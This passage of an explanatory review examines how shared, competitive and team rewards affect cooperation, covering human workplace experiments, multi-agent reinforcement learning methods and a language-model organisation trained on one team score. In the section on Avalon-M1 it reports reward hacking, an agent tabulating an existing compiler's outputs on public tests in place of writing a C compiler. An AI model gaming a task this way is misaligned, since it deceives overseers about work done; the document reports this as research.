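The motivational effect also seems to fade with experience. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play both versions for 40 rounds. People were more likely to cooperate with a rival present at first, but cooperation declined and the difference disappeared. The researchers think that players learned how the game worked and adapted. In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein also found that players who could not talk to each other gradually learned that taking part did not pay. But in the minimal-effort contest, effort was still high after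 ten rounds. Ten rounds is much shorter than 40, but players also had a financial reason to keep their effort up, since a team with a low minimum would probably get nothing.

Repetition can have a different effect when the same people can respond to each other. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary models to study repeated interaction and competition between groups. Cooperation was reliably supported only when the two were combined. Under the strategies that evolved, individuals often returned cooperation within their group and were uncooperative toward outsiders, and a behavioral experiment in Papua New Guinea found the same pattern. The models concern how social motives could have evolved over many generations, so they do not show that a manager can produce the same effect by announcing a contest.

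### A sales contest in 122 shops

In 2013, Delfgaauw and colleagues tested a contest between teams in a Dutch chain of 122 shops selling clothes, shoes and sports goods. They randomly chose 72 shops to compete in groups of four for six weeks, and the other 50 carried on as usual. In each group, everyone at the shop with the highest sales growth won a bonus. Full-time employees received €75, about 2.8% of six weeks' pay. The competing shops also received weekly posters with the rankings.

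A contest suits this business because much of what affects sales is outside the staff's control. Weekly changes that affected the whole chain, such as weather, holidays and advertising, accounted for 58% of the variation in sales growth. They would have made a fixed target too easy in some weeks and too hard in others, but they affect all four competitors alike. The researchers grouped shops with similar past growth so that each had a realistic chance of winning. They also reassigned seven shops so that neighbors wouldn't compete, which limited opportunities for collusion and sabotage.

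Sales growth was 1.5 percentage points higher in the competing shops than in the control shops, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3 points or more, so a small benefit is quite possible. The control shops had no bonus, so the experiment also did not test whether a contest works better than team pay without a rival.

The contest's effect depended on how well the staff got on. Before the contest, employees answered questions about social cohesion, such as whether they were friends and liked to spend time together outside work. The estimated effect was 2.1 points larger for each additional standard deviation of cohesion. It was close to zero in shops with low or moderate cohesion and statistically significant only in about the most cohesive quarter of shops. This fits the theory Delfgaauw and colleagues set out to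 test, that people who care about their coworkers free-ride less because they value their coworkers' share of the bonus.

This result is evidence against the idea that competition helps teams whose members do not get on. But a team can have low cohesion without conflict, since colleagues who never meet after work may still be civil. The researchers also did not assign cohesion at random, so something else about friendly shops could have made the contest work. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for leadership style, commitment to the team's goals, team size and the mix of staff.

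On average, only 35% of a shop's employees completed the survey before the six-week contest and 23% afterwards, and those who did may have differed from their colleagues. Employees reported slightly more helping after the contest, by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, but the effect was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers analysed shop averages. Reported peer pressure did not change significantly, and neither did cohesion, which rose by only 0.04 points.

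Other experiments cited by Delfgaauw and colleagues suggest that how people respond to team pay depends on who their teammates are. Babcock and colleagues (2015) paid students to visit the gym and the library. Team incentives worked better than individual ones when teammates knew each other, and worse when a teammate was anonymous. Corgnet and colleagues (2019) found that people on team pay performed worse if one of their co-workers was a robot, while people on individual pay did not. The drop was larger among more altruistic people, as would be expected if people on team pay work hard partly to benefit another person.

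### Team pay among hostile colleagues

The best evidence on rewards under real hostility comes from *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms* (Hjort, 2014), which studied a flower-packing plant in Kenya. The plant's 924 workers came in roughly equal numbers from two rival political blocs, one led by the Kikuyu and the other by the Luo. They worked in teams of three, in which a supplier sorted roses and passed them to two processors, who each tied them into bunches.

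At first, a processor earned a piece rate for each rose they finished, and the supplier earned half that rate for every rose the team finished. A supplier who held back roses from a processor therefore lost money too. Workers moved between teams almost at random as people went on leave and returned, so Hjort could compare teams of different composition while controlling for each worker's productivity.

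Suppliers held back roses anyway. Teams with two processors from the supplier's rival bloc produced 8% less than single-bloc teams. Teams with one rival processor produced 5% less, because the supplier favored the other processor. The favored processor produced 7% more than a processor in a single-bloc team, and the rival produced 18% less.

After the disputed presidential election of December 2007, violence between the two blocs killed more than 1,200 people across the country. The plant kept operating under the same pay rules for the next six weeks, but output losses in mixed teams nearly doubled. On 11 February 2008, the plant introduced team pay, under which each of a team's two processors earned half the old piece rate for every rose either of them finished. The table gives output relative to single-bloc teams.

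| | 2007: individual pay | Early 2008: violence, individual pay | Rest of 2008: team pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor from the rival bloc | −5% | −9% | −5% |
| Both processors from the rival bloc | −8% | −16% | −16% |

Team pay brought teams with one rival processor back to where they had been before the violence. It also eliminated a 30% gap in output between the favored processor and the rival. But it did not help teams with two rival processors.

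Hjort's model explains why. Suppose the supplier puts weight θ on a colleague's earnings, where θ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The supplier earns *w* per rose. Under individual pay, the processor who finishes the rose earns 2*w*, so the rose is worth *w*(1 + 2θ) to the supplier. If θ is 0.2 for a member of the supplier's own bloc and −0.2 for a rival (invented values), a rose is worth 1.4*w* when it goes to the bloc member and 0.6*w* when it goes to the rival. The supplier gains from supplying either processor, but has good reason to favor the bloc member.

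Under team pay, both processors earn *w* from each rose, no matter who finishes it. A rose is then worth *w*(1 + θ₁ + θ₂) to the supplier, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights the supplier puts on the two processors' earnings. With one friend and one rival, a rose is worth 1.0*w* whichever processor gets it, so the supplier no longer gains by favoring the friend. With two rivals it is worth 0.6*w*, as before. Team pay prevents the supplier from choosing who benefits, but it doesn't make the supplier want rivals to earn more.

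Free-riding was a small problem. When team pay began, output in single-bloc teams fell by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Hjort thinks there may have been little free-riding because the processors sat where they could easily see each other work. Total output at the plant rose because about half of all teams had one rival processor.

The change in pay was not randomised. Every team switched on the same day, so Hjort cannot rule out that something else changed at about that time, although this should matter less for comparisons between types of team. Social pressure may also have contributed, because under team pay a favored processor earned money from the rival's roses and had a reason to tell the supplier to share them out properly. Hjort argues that pressure alone does not easily explain the whole pattern, including the sharp fall during the violence.

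The plant shows both effects of a dispute unusually clearly. Output fell in January 2008, when feelings worsened but payoffs stayed the same. It partly recovered in February after the pay rule changed, even though hostility continued. Hjort found no sign that the losses from hostility shrank in the nine months after the violence ended. He estimated that separating the two blocs would have increased output by 4% before the violence and 8% after it began, but the managers never did this. They may have feared making relations worse, since the workers also lived together on the farm.

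Nobody at the plant competed for a prize, so the study is evidence about shared rewards when coworkers are hostile to each other. It suggests that a shared reward can work quite well when they act on that hostility by favoring one colleague over another.

### Prizes inside the team

Competition between teammates has worked less well, at least when they can help each other. Dutcher and colleagues tested it in a laboratory in Innsbruck with teams whose members had high or low ability. Each member chose how much effort to put into their own work and how much to help or sabotage each teammate. Everyone earned a piece rate on the team's total output. In the competitive versions, one member also won a bonus, with each member's chance of winning equal to their share of the team's output.

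Their model predicts that a bonus can raise the cost of work to every member without raising the team's output. In a simplified team of four equally able members with a piece rate of 1 and no bonus, each member puts 1 unit of effort into their own work and gives 1 unit of help to each of the other three. Each member's output is 1 + 3 = 4, so the team's is 16. With a bonus of 64, each member puts 4 units into their own work and gives no help, so the team's output is still 16. But if the cost of effort and help is half the square of each amount, each member's cost rises from 2 to 8. A larger bonus would lead to sabotage.

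In the experiment, the bonus raised effort and reduced help, but the results were mostly less favorable to competition than the model predicted. A moderate bonus nearly eliminated helping and raised effort by less than predicted, so output was sometimes lower than with no bonus. A large bonus also raised effort by less than predicted. It caused less sabotage than predicted, apparently because people disliked harming their teammates, but output was still no higher than with no bonus. In the earlier experiment by Danilov and colleagues, where team members were equally able, the results were closer to that study's predictions. Participants there made one paid decision after extensive training, while those in Innsbruck played repeatedly in the same team.

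Unequal ability makes the problem harder. In Dutcher and colleagues' model, help is more productive when it goes to a stronger member, as when junior lawyers take routine work off a senior one. Stronger members also switch from helping to sabotage at a smaller bonus than weaker members do, because they have a better chance of winning and want to protect it. When the researchers added more high-ability members to a competitive team, members put in more effort and gave less help than predicted. Teams with equal numbers of strong and weak members did slightly better than all others, including teams whose members all had the same ability.

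Field studies give similar results. Drago and Garvey (1998), cited by Dutcher and colleagues, suggest that workers help each other less when promotion incentives are strong. In an experiment by Bandiera and colleagues (2005), cited by Delfgaauw and colleagues, fruit pickers became more productive when individual pay replaced pay that depended on relative performance. The gain was largest among pickers with social ties to each other, who had apparently been holding back because working faster hurt their friends' pay. Competition within a team can therefore reduce effort if the members like each other, even when nobody can help or sabotage.

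Buser and Dreber (2016), also cited by Dutcher and colleagues, found that people cooperated less after competing for a prize. The result was much the same when the researchers gave out the prize at random, so some of the drop in cooperation may come from unequal rewards rather than competition.

The effect of competition also depends on whether the team needs to be fast or accurate. Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2003), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Team Performance*, studied 75 four-person teams doing a simulated task. Teams were faster when members competed with each other and more accurate when they shared a reward. This may be because people can work faster on their own but need their teammates' information to avoid mistakes.

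### Competition and conflict together

None of the studies above tests whether competition helps teams in conflict. The claim combines findings about competition in teams that were mostly not in conflict with findings about conflict in workplaces that used other rewards. A test would need to compare competitive and shared rewards both in teams whose members are in conflict and in teams whose members are not. If the claim is right, competition should help the teams in conflict more than it helps the others.

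Hjort's model suggests what such an experiment might find. Suppose a plant like the one in Kenya offered every member of the best team a prize of *P*. Winning would be worth *P*(1 + θ₁ + θ₂) to the supplier, since the two colleagues would also win. With the same invented weights as before, this is 1.4*P* in a friendly team, 1.0*P* with one rival processor and 0.6*P* with two. A team prize would therefore appeal least to the people who dislike their teammates most. The Dutch contest fits this prediction, since it worked best in the friendliest shops.

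Competition between teams would help hostile teams most only if the rivalry changed how members feel about each other. Experiments with the intergroup prisoner's dilemma make this plausible, because people cooperated more when they faced a rival group, even though their payoffs gave them no reason to. But those participants were not enemies beforehand, and the extra cooperation disappeared when they played for long enough. The Dutch survey also found no meaningful change in cohesion, although a €75 bonus may be too small to change anyone's feelings.

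In the model, a prize inside the team has a different effect. If a member wins *V* that would otherwise go to a colleague, the win is worth *V*(1 − θ), which is 1.2*V* if the colleague is a rival and 0.8*V* if the colleague is a friend. Hostile teammates should therefore compete harder. This might raise output if each person works separately, but in a team like the Kenyan one it would give the supplier another reason to hold back roses.

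The personality measures in Beersma and colleagues' experiment offer the closest support for the claim. Teams of extroverted and agreeable people performed better with a shared reward, while teams low on those traits performed better with a competitive one. Disagreeable people are perhaps more likely to end up in conflict, but the researchers measured personality rather than conflict. Agreeable people can also have serious disputes, and the experiment does not show which reward would suit them then.

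## Training experiments with game-playing agents

A small neural network that learns a game from scratch starts by acting at random, and almost everything it then learns depends on the reward. In experiments with people, a change in pay affects only part of what they do, because they also bring habits, loyalties and grudges. Most experiments with small game-playing networks date from 2015 to 2023, before researchers began to train teams of large language models.

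Many experiments with game-playing agents use Q-learning. Each agent's network estimates the total reward likely to follow from each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, which researchers call exploration. The training program then compares the estimate with the reward the agent received and corrects the network.

### The lazy agent

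*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) explains the "lazy agent" problem with the example of two agents learning to play football as a team. Both receive a point for every goal, and one becomes a good scorer before the other does. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so it learns to stop shooting.

Suppose the stronger player scores on 30% of its shots and the weaker player on 10% (invented numbers). Whenever the weaker player takes a shot that its teammate could have taken, the team's expected reward falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so training makes such shots rarer. With enough practice the weaker player might have reached 40%, but it stops shooting before it gets that practice.

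The weaker footballer becomes idle because its exploration lowers the reward it shares with its teammate. This differs from free-riding in Holmstrom's model, where members hold back because effort is a burden to them. The footballer receives no penalty for effort, so a designer who removes every such penalty can still end up with a lazy agent.

Sunehag and colleagues saw this happen when they trained two agents as a single centralised learner, which chose both agents' actions together. Training each agent separately on the team's reward causes two other problems. First, an agent is also rewarded for things its teammate did out of its sight. If it happens to be spinning in a corner when the teammate scores, training makes spinning more likely. Second, the teammate's behaviour keeps changing as it learns.

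### Splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues keep the shared reward but have the networks learn to split its expected value into a part for each agent:

*Q*(team) ≈ *Q*₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + *Q*₂(*h*₂, *a*₂) + …

Here *hᵢ* is what agent *i* has seen and done so far, and *aᵢ* is its action. They call this value decomposition.

At each step, the training program adds up the agents' estimates for the actions they took and compares the sum with the team's result. If the estimates are 2 and 1 and the result is 5, the sum is 2 too low, and the program passes this error back through the addition to correct both networks. A single correction doesn't show which agent earned the reward. Over many games, the observations of an agent about to deliver an item predict a reward and those of its distant teammate do not, so the carrier's network comes to account for most of the value. After training, each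 agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, and together these choices maximise the sum.

The tests took place in small mazes where two agents could see only a few squares around them. In a game called Fetch, the team got 3 points when an agent picked up an item and 5 when it brought the item back. Across the games, value decomposition clearly outperformed both centralised and independent learning. But in a version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, agents with separate networks became lazy even with value decomposition. Sharing one set of weights solved the problem, presumably because each agent could then use what the other had learned. An operator who combines models from different developers cannot share weights between them.

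Shared weights caused a separate problem in Checkers, a game with unequal agents. One agent gained the team 10 points for each apple it ate and lost the team 10 for each lemon, while the other gained or lost only 1. The best plan is for the low-scoring agent to eat the lemons that block the way and leave the apples to its teammate, since each lemon then loses the team 1 point instead of 10. Individual reward would discourage this, because the low-scoring agent would lose a point for every lemon and gain nothing from its teammate's apples. Shared reward makes the plan worthwhile, but the tenfold difference in rewards made it hard for the agents to learn with the same weights.

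A sum also cannot describe every kind of teamwork. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, demonstrate this with a game in which one agent first chooses between a safe option, which always pays the team 7, and a risky one. After the risky choice, both agents choose A or B, and the team receives:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Chooses B** | 1 | 8 |

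Switching from A to B adds 1 to the reward if the other agent chooses A and 7 if the other agent chooses B. A sum of the agents' separate values has to give the switch the same value in both cases. The best compromise is 4, which makes the estimated value of both choosing B 6.5 instead of 8. That is less than the safe reward of 7, so agents trained with value decomposition learned to take the 7.

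QMIX replaces the sum with a small network that can combine the agents' estimates in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's:

∂*Q*(team)/∂*Qᵢ* ≥ 0.

This condition ensures that the team's estimate is highest when each agent picks the action it rates highest. Addition also satisfies it, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so QMIX can represent everything that value decomposition can and more. During training, the mixing network also uses the full state of the game, which the individual agents cannot see. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and took the risky option.

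Rashid and colleagues then tested QMIX on battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit, the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, and all agents received the same reward for damage, kills and victory. Independent Q-learners never learned to win consistently. QMIX did best overall, and its lead over value decomposition was largest on maps where the team had different types of unit. On one of these maps, agents trained with QMIX learned to block the enemy's Zealots with their own while their Stalkers fired from a safe distance.

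The condition excludes some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two coding agents should each edit a file only if the other leaves it alone. The best action for each then depends on what the other is doing at the same moment, and QMIX can only approximate the value of such choices.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

COMA assigns credit by comparing what an agent did with what it might have done. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a central critic that sees the whole game and every agent's action. For each agent, the training program then calculates

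advantage = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σ π(*u*′) *Q*(*s*, *u* with *u*′ in place of the agent's own action),

where *s* is the state of the game, *u* is the set of actions the agents took, and π(*u*′) is the probability that the agent would have chosen *u*′. The sum covers all the actions open to that agent, while its teammates' actions stay fixed.

This is the same comparison as in the example of the careful and skimming reviewer, but it uses the critic's predictions instead of real results. Subtracting the average removes noise, and Foerster and colleagues prove that it does not change the expected update.

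"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on battles in the original StarCraft, again with one shared reward. The table gives the percentage of battles won. Where the paper tested two versions of a simpler method, the table shows the better one.

| Team | Hand-written rule | Separate critics | Central critic, no counterfactual | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
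| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA beat the other learning methods on every map. But on three of the four maps, most of its advantage over separate critics came from giving the critic information about the whole game, and the counterfactual comparison added only 4 to 8 points. COMA did worst with the only team that had two types of unit, where it did less well than a simple rule that makes every unit advance and attack one enemy at a time.

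### PPO on the team's reward alone

A few years later, *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested a simpler method that does not divide credit among agents, an independent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy. A second network learns how much reward to expect. In the independent version, each agent estimates its expected reward from local information. This version did as well as or better than the leading joint-learning methods on a standard set of StarCraft II battles.

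Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) considered those results still worse than QMIX's overall, so they ran a larger comparison in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They tested independent PPO and a version whose second network also sees global information during training. The version with global information matched or beat QMIX's median win rate on all 23 maps, and independent PPO did so on 21. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, PPO won 94% of the time with global information and 70% without it, compared with 39% for QMIX. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which COMA performed clearly worse than QMIX.

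Global information mattered more in larger teams. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, both versions of PPO scored about 24 points with two players. With five players, independent PPO dropped to 20.8, while the version with global information scored 23.0.

PPO may succeed because it changes each policy slowly, which gives teammates time to adapt. Yu and colleagues found that PPO did worse when it reused the same games for too many updates or allowed larger changes to the policy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise suggest that independent PPO copes well with some of the changes that other learning agents cause. If so, unstable learning caused part of the problem that had seemed to come from dividing credit among teammates.

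Lazy agents may still be a problem despite these results. In nearly all of Yu and colleagues' tests, the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions and shared one set of weights. Sharing weights also eliminated laziness in Fetch, so the test conditions were unusually favorable for PPO. Yu and colleagues list teams of dissimilar agents as future work.

Researchers have since applied this simple approach to language models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that central critics and mixing networks do not scale well to the vast range of text that such models read and write. They instead apply a form of group relative policy optimisation to the team's reward and update every agent with the same score. *Avalon-M1* also cites the PPO results to explain its choice to train all agents on one collective signal.

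### From competition to cooperation in Pong

All of these methods keep a shared reward and change how the training program uses it. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) changed the reward in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They had two independent Q-learners play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball back. A player who missed the ball always got −1. The other player got ρ, which the researchers varied between −1 and +1.

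At ρ = +1, the game is ordinary competitive Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever either misses, so the reward is shared. At ρ = 0, each player is penalised only for its own misses, which is close to individual reward, although its opponent's shots still affect how often it misses.

In both the competitive and the cooperative game, the agents got better at returning the ball. Competitive agents also learned to serve quickly, since each rally was a chance to score. Cooperative agents learned to hit the ball straight across without using the walls. In some rallies, both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball back and forth for a very long time. The edge helped because a random move could take a paddle in only one direction. Tampuu and colleagues report a progression from competitive to cooperative behavior between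 the two extremes.

The cooperative agents also took a long time to serve. They could only lose points by playing, so they benefited from delaying the start. This apparent lack of effort came from a flaw in what the shared reward measured, not from free-riding, since the delay helped both agents equally. Similarly, a team of coding agents that loses points for bugs and gains none for working features could learn to write as little code as possible.

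### How much of the reward to share

Pong has only two players, so it can't show what happens when agents belong to a small team inside a larger group. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied this by adding a third term to the mixed reward. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that add up to 1, and its reward is

*R* = ψ × own reward + φ × team's average reward + ω × whole group's average reward.

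The agent receives only its individual reward when ψ = 1, shares its reward fully with its team when φ = 1, and shares it fully with everyone when ω = 1. Teams in these experiments did not compete for a prize.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the researchers divided 25 agents into five teams and paired them at random. Each agent could see its partner's team. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5. Agents rewarded individually quickly learned to defect against everyone, while agents that shared rewards with the whole group learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible outcome in this game.

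Sharing rewards only within the team had a less predictable effect. Cooperating with an outsider loses the team 1 point and gains it nothing in that round, so agents should cooperate only with teammates. Yet almost all learned to cooperate with both. Radke and colleagues suggest that the strong rewards from cooperating with teammates carried over. But across the nine combinations of point losses and pairing probabilities they tried, fully team-focused agents learned to cooperate in only five.

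The other game, Cleanup, requires a division of labour. Six agents, in three teams of two, share an orchard and a river. Eating an apple earns an agent 1 point, but apples grow only if an agent cleans the river, which earns no points. The researchers tested 21 credos, running each eight times. The table shows four of them and how much of each apple's value goes to each agent, calculated from the formula.

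| Weight on own / team / everyone | Picker gets | Picker's teammate gets | Each other agent gets | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230 |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 306 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 250 |

Fully individual reward did worst. Full sharing did better, but putting a weight of 0.2 on each agent's own reward raised the average 33% above the full-sharing level. Under full sharing, the group typically settled into four cleaners and two pickers. The cleaners received a sixth of the reward for every apple without picking any, and they never learned that the group would do better if some of them switched to picking. The 0.2 weight doubled what an agent got for picking an apple, and the group moved to two cleaners and four pickers.

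High weights on the team worked for a similar reason. In two of the three teams, one member learned to clean while the other picked, and the picker's shared reward was enough to keep the cleaner working. When the weight on an agent's own reward rose to 0.4, only one team fully divided the work this way, and the agents did not clean the river enough.

Under full sharing, each agent's reward is the group's average, so the best possible average is at least as high as under any other credo. The 33% gain must therefore come from what the agents learned. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward, and they acknowledge that earlier studies of Cleanup got their highest rewards from full sharing. A better learning method might remove the advantage of self-interest. The experiment is good evidence that some individual reward can help agents find their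 roles, but how much is best probably depends on the task and the training method.

They also suggest adjusting the weights during training, for example by making an agent more self-interested when it gets too little feedback on its own actions. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) develops this idea into a framework in which agents tune their own credos.

### Agents with different preferences

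Every agent in Radke and colleagues' experiments had the same credo, but in a mixed team, one agent may have been rewarded during training for its own results and another for helping. In 2020, McKee and colleagues studied such differences using populations whose members put different weights on their own and other agents' rewards. They reported that agents from these varied populations learned better and more general policies than agents from uniform ones. Their study concerned differences in preferences, but agents in a team can also differ in capability.

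McKee and colleagues also warn that a group's average reward can hide large inequalities. In Cleanup, a cleaner that is rewarded individually earns nothing while it cleans, however much the pickers benefit. Full sharing removes this inequality by definition. Radke and colleagues found that the credos with the highest average rewards also had high equality, because pickers shared enough with cleaners. For trained agents, inequality matters mainly because an agent that receives nothing for a necessary job will learn to stop doing it.

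### Teams against teams

Two of the best-known successes in this field involved competition between teams. In capture the flag, agents learned to take the other team's flag and defend their own. In hide-and-seek, a team of hiders tried to stay out of sight of a team of seekers. Yu and colleagues cite OpenAI's hide-and-seek project as an example of agents developing human-like tool use. Radke and colleagues describe both as zero-sum games in which teammates worked for their team's goals, so the teams competed with each other while teammates shared a reward.

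These projects show that agents can learn skilled teamwork under between-team competition. They don't show that competition caused it, because the task in these games depends on having a rival. Hiders have nothing to hide from without seekers, whereas the Dutch shops could sell shoes with or without a contest, which let researchers compare the two. A rival that learns also gives the other team steadily harder problems to practise on, and that practice could improve teamwork even without a prize for winning.

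A researcher could separate these effects by training two copies of a team against the same recorded opponents, in the same order of difficulty. One copy would receive a reward for beating a rival team's score, and the other a shared reward for its own score. If both learned equally well, the benefit would come from the practice and the shared reward. The StarCraft experiments are closer to the second copy's training, since their built-in opponents did not learn. The agents still developed sophisticated teamwork.

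The researcher would also need a measure of skill other than the reward. In a zero-sum game the two teams' rewards always add up to zero, so if both teams improve equally, their average reward stays the same. Testing each team against a fixed opponent, for example, would show whether it had improved.

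## Language models trained on a team's reward

Unlike a small game-playing network, a language model has already learned from human text how colleagues divide work, answer questions and criticise drafts, so training it on a team's reward changes existing habits. The feedback is also much sparser than in a video game, because a run of millions of tokens may produce only one number to learn from.

### One score for a whole organisation

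The most detailed evidence comes from *Avalon-M1*, in which the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive. It reads the task, plans a team and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role such as "Data Engineer". The agents share files and a message board, and any of them can read a teammate's full record of work. They all run on the same weights, so a data engineer and a reviewer differ only in the instructions, files and messages in their context.

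The tasks came from 147 training environments, ranging from mathematical proofs to rebuilding software and simulated betting. The training program runs 16 organisations on the same task and adds up each organisation's rewards. It then compares the 16 totals to calculate each organisation's advantage, and applies that advantage to every token its agents wrote. A specialist that fixes the decisive bug therefore gets the same credit as one in the same organisation that contributes nothing useful. Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), also updates every agent with the team's score.

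Such crude credit can still teach an agent to work, because it is right on average even though it is wrong in many individual runs. Suppose 8 of the 16 organisations succeed, so that each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The tester idles in eight runs, three of which succeed, and works in the other eight, five of which succeed. Of the idle runs, the three successes make idling more likely and the five failures make it less likely, so training discourages idling overall.

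But if idling made only a small difference, 16 runs would often give the wrong answer about whether it helped or hurt. General Reasoning therefore used between 200 and 900 groups of runs in each training step, and still considers that small for such a noisy signal. *Avalon-M1* also leaves open whether the method would work for hundreds of agents.

When a team shares a single score, all its members get credit if one agent cheats. In one environment, organisations of agents had to write a C compiler. One agent instead ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored its outputs in a table. This scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt had scored 289. If nobody catches such a run, training also reinforces everything the agent's teammates wrote in it.

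The reward in *Avalon-M1* combines the team's result with penalties for malformed or failed tool calls and for organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. Because of the hiring penalty, the size of the teams is little evidence of whether the model would otherwise have chosen to work in a team.

The reward includes no penalty for using tokens. Each run has a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and the organisation keeps whatever it has earned when time runs out. Two organisations that earn the same amount get the same reward, even if one finishes early. Agents in this system have no private cost of effort, so they lack the reason to free-ride that members have in Holmstrom's model.

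### Help and division of labour

An agent that receives the whole team's reward gains as much from a teammate's progress as from its own. During training, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. In one run late in training, a specialist working on football betting looked for the team's model in the shared files, did not find it, and messaged the teammate who was building it to offer help.

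Some of the increase may come from longer runs. The average run lengthened from 1.3 to 2.5 hours during training, which gave specialists more opportunities to offer help. The measure also counts plans and offers, not how often the help improved the result.

The evidence on agents checking each other's work is stronger, because *Avalon-M1* measures how much of it they do per hour. Agents used about 900 tokens an hour writing and reading peer reviews early in training and 2,900 at the end. In one proof task, a critic found a counterexample to a teammate's lemma. The team submitted another member's proof instead and got full marks.

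The organisations also changed how they divided software projects. Early on, 71% of their opening plans gave each specialist a component to build, but by the end only 36% did. Plans in which one agent did most of the building while others tested and reviewed its work rose from 22% to 49%. The lead engineers made twice as many production tool calls as other specialists. An operator who judged effort by such calls might mistake the others for free-riders, even though their job was to check the lead engineer's work.

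### How much of the gain comes from extra tokens

With up to eight specialists, the trained model outperformed itself working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score was 3.6 points higher. It gained most on tasks that several agents can divide, such as professional and research work, and did not gain on coding.

However, the organisation usually wrote four to eight times as much text as the single agent. General Reasoning therefore tested two other ways to use the extra computing power. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model selected one of their answers. The table shows percentage scores on six of the benchmarks.

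| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation of up to eight specialists | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Hard web searches (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
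| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent given the same number of tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from writing more, and only a little from working together. The eight separate agents' average score was within a point of the organisation's.

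The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. At standardised generation speeds, it took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, because its members worked at the same time. One would expect this from training with a deadline.

Training seems to have taught the model to use an organisation. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, built from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower on average as an organisation of eight specialists than alone with the same tools. But *Avalon-M1* notes that Nemotron may have had trouble with the unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork.

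General Reasoning did not train a version with individual rewards or a single-agent version with the same amount of computing. Its results show that a model can learn useful teamwork from one shared score, but not that shared reward works better than the alternatives. All the agents also share weights, so what the model learns as a tester is available when it acts as a coder, an advantage that agents that learn separately do not have.

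### Cooperation outside the training tasks

General Reasoning also had the model play several games it had not trained on, to see how the shared reward had affected its behavior more widely. The earliest results are from training step 50 of 200.

In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49% of their endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150. Contributions then recovered to 50–53% by steps 186–200, about the same as at step 50. A single test at step 100 would have led to the opposite conclusion about how shared reward affects cooperation from a single test at step 150.

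When the agents could punish each other, they contributed 94–97% throughout training. Without punishment, contributions started high but later fell. From step 150 onwards, no agent contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100.

Another game, the stag hunt, tests trust. Each of eight agents chooses stag or hare. Hare guarantees 4 tokens, while stag pays more only if at least six choose it. As in the minimal-effort game, agents have no reason to hold back if they expect enough others to cooperate. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but they did not use more self-interested language.

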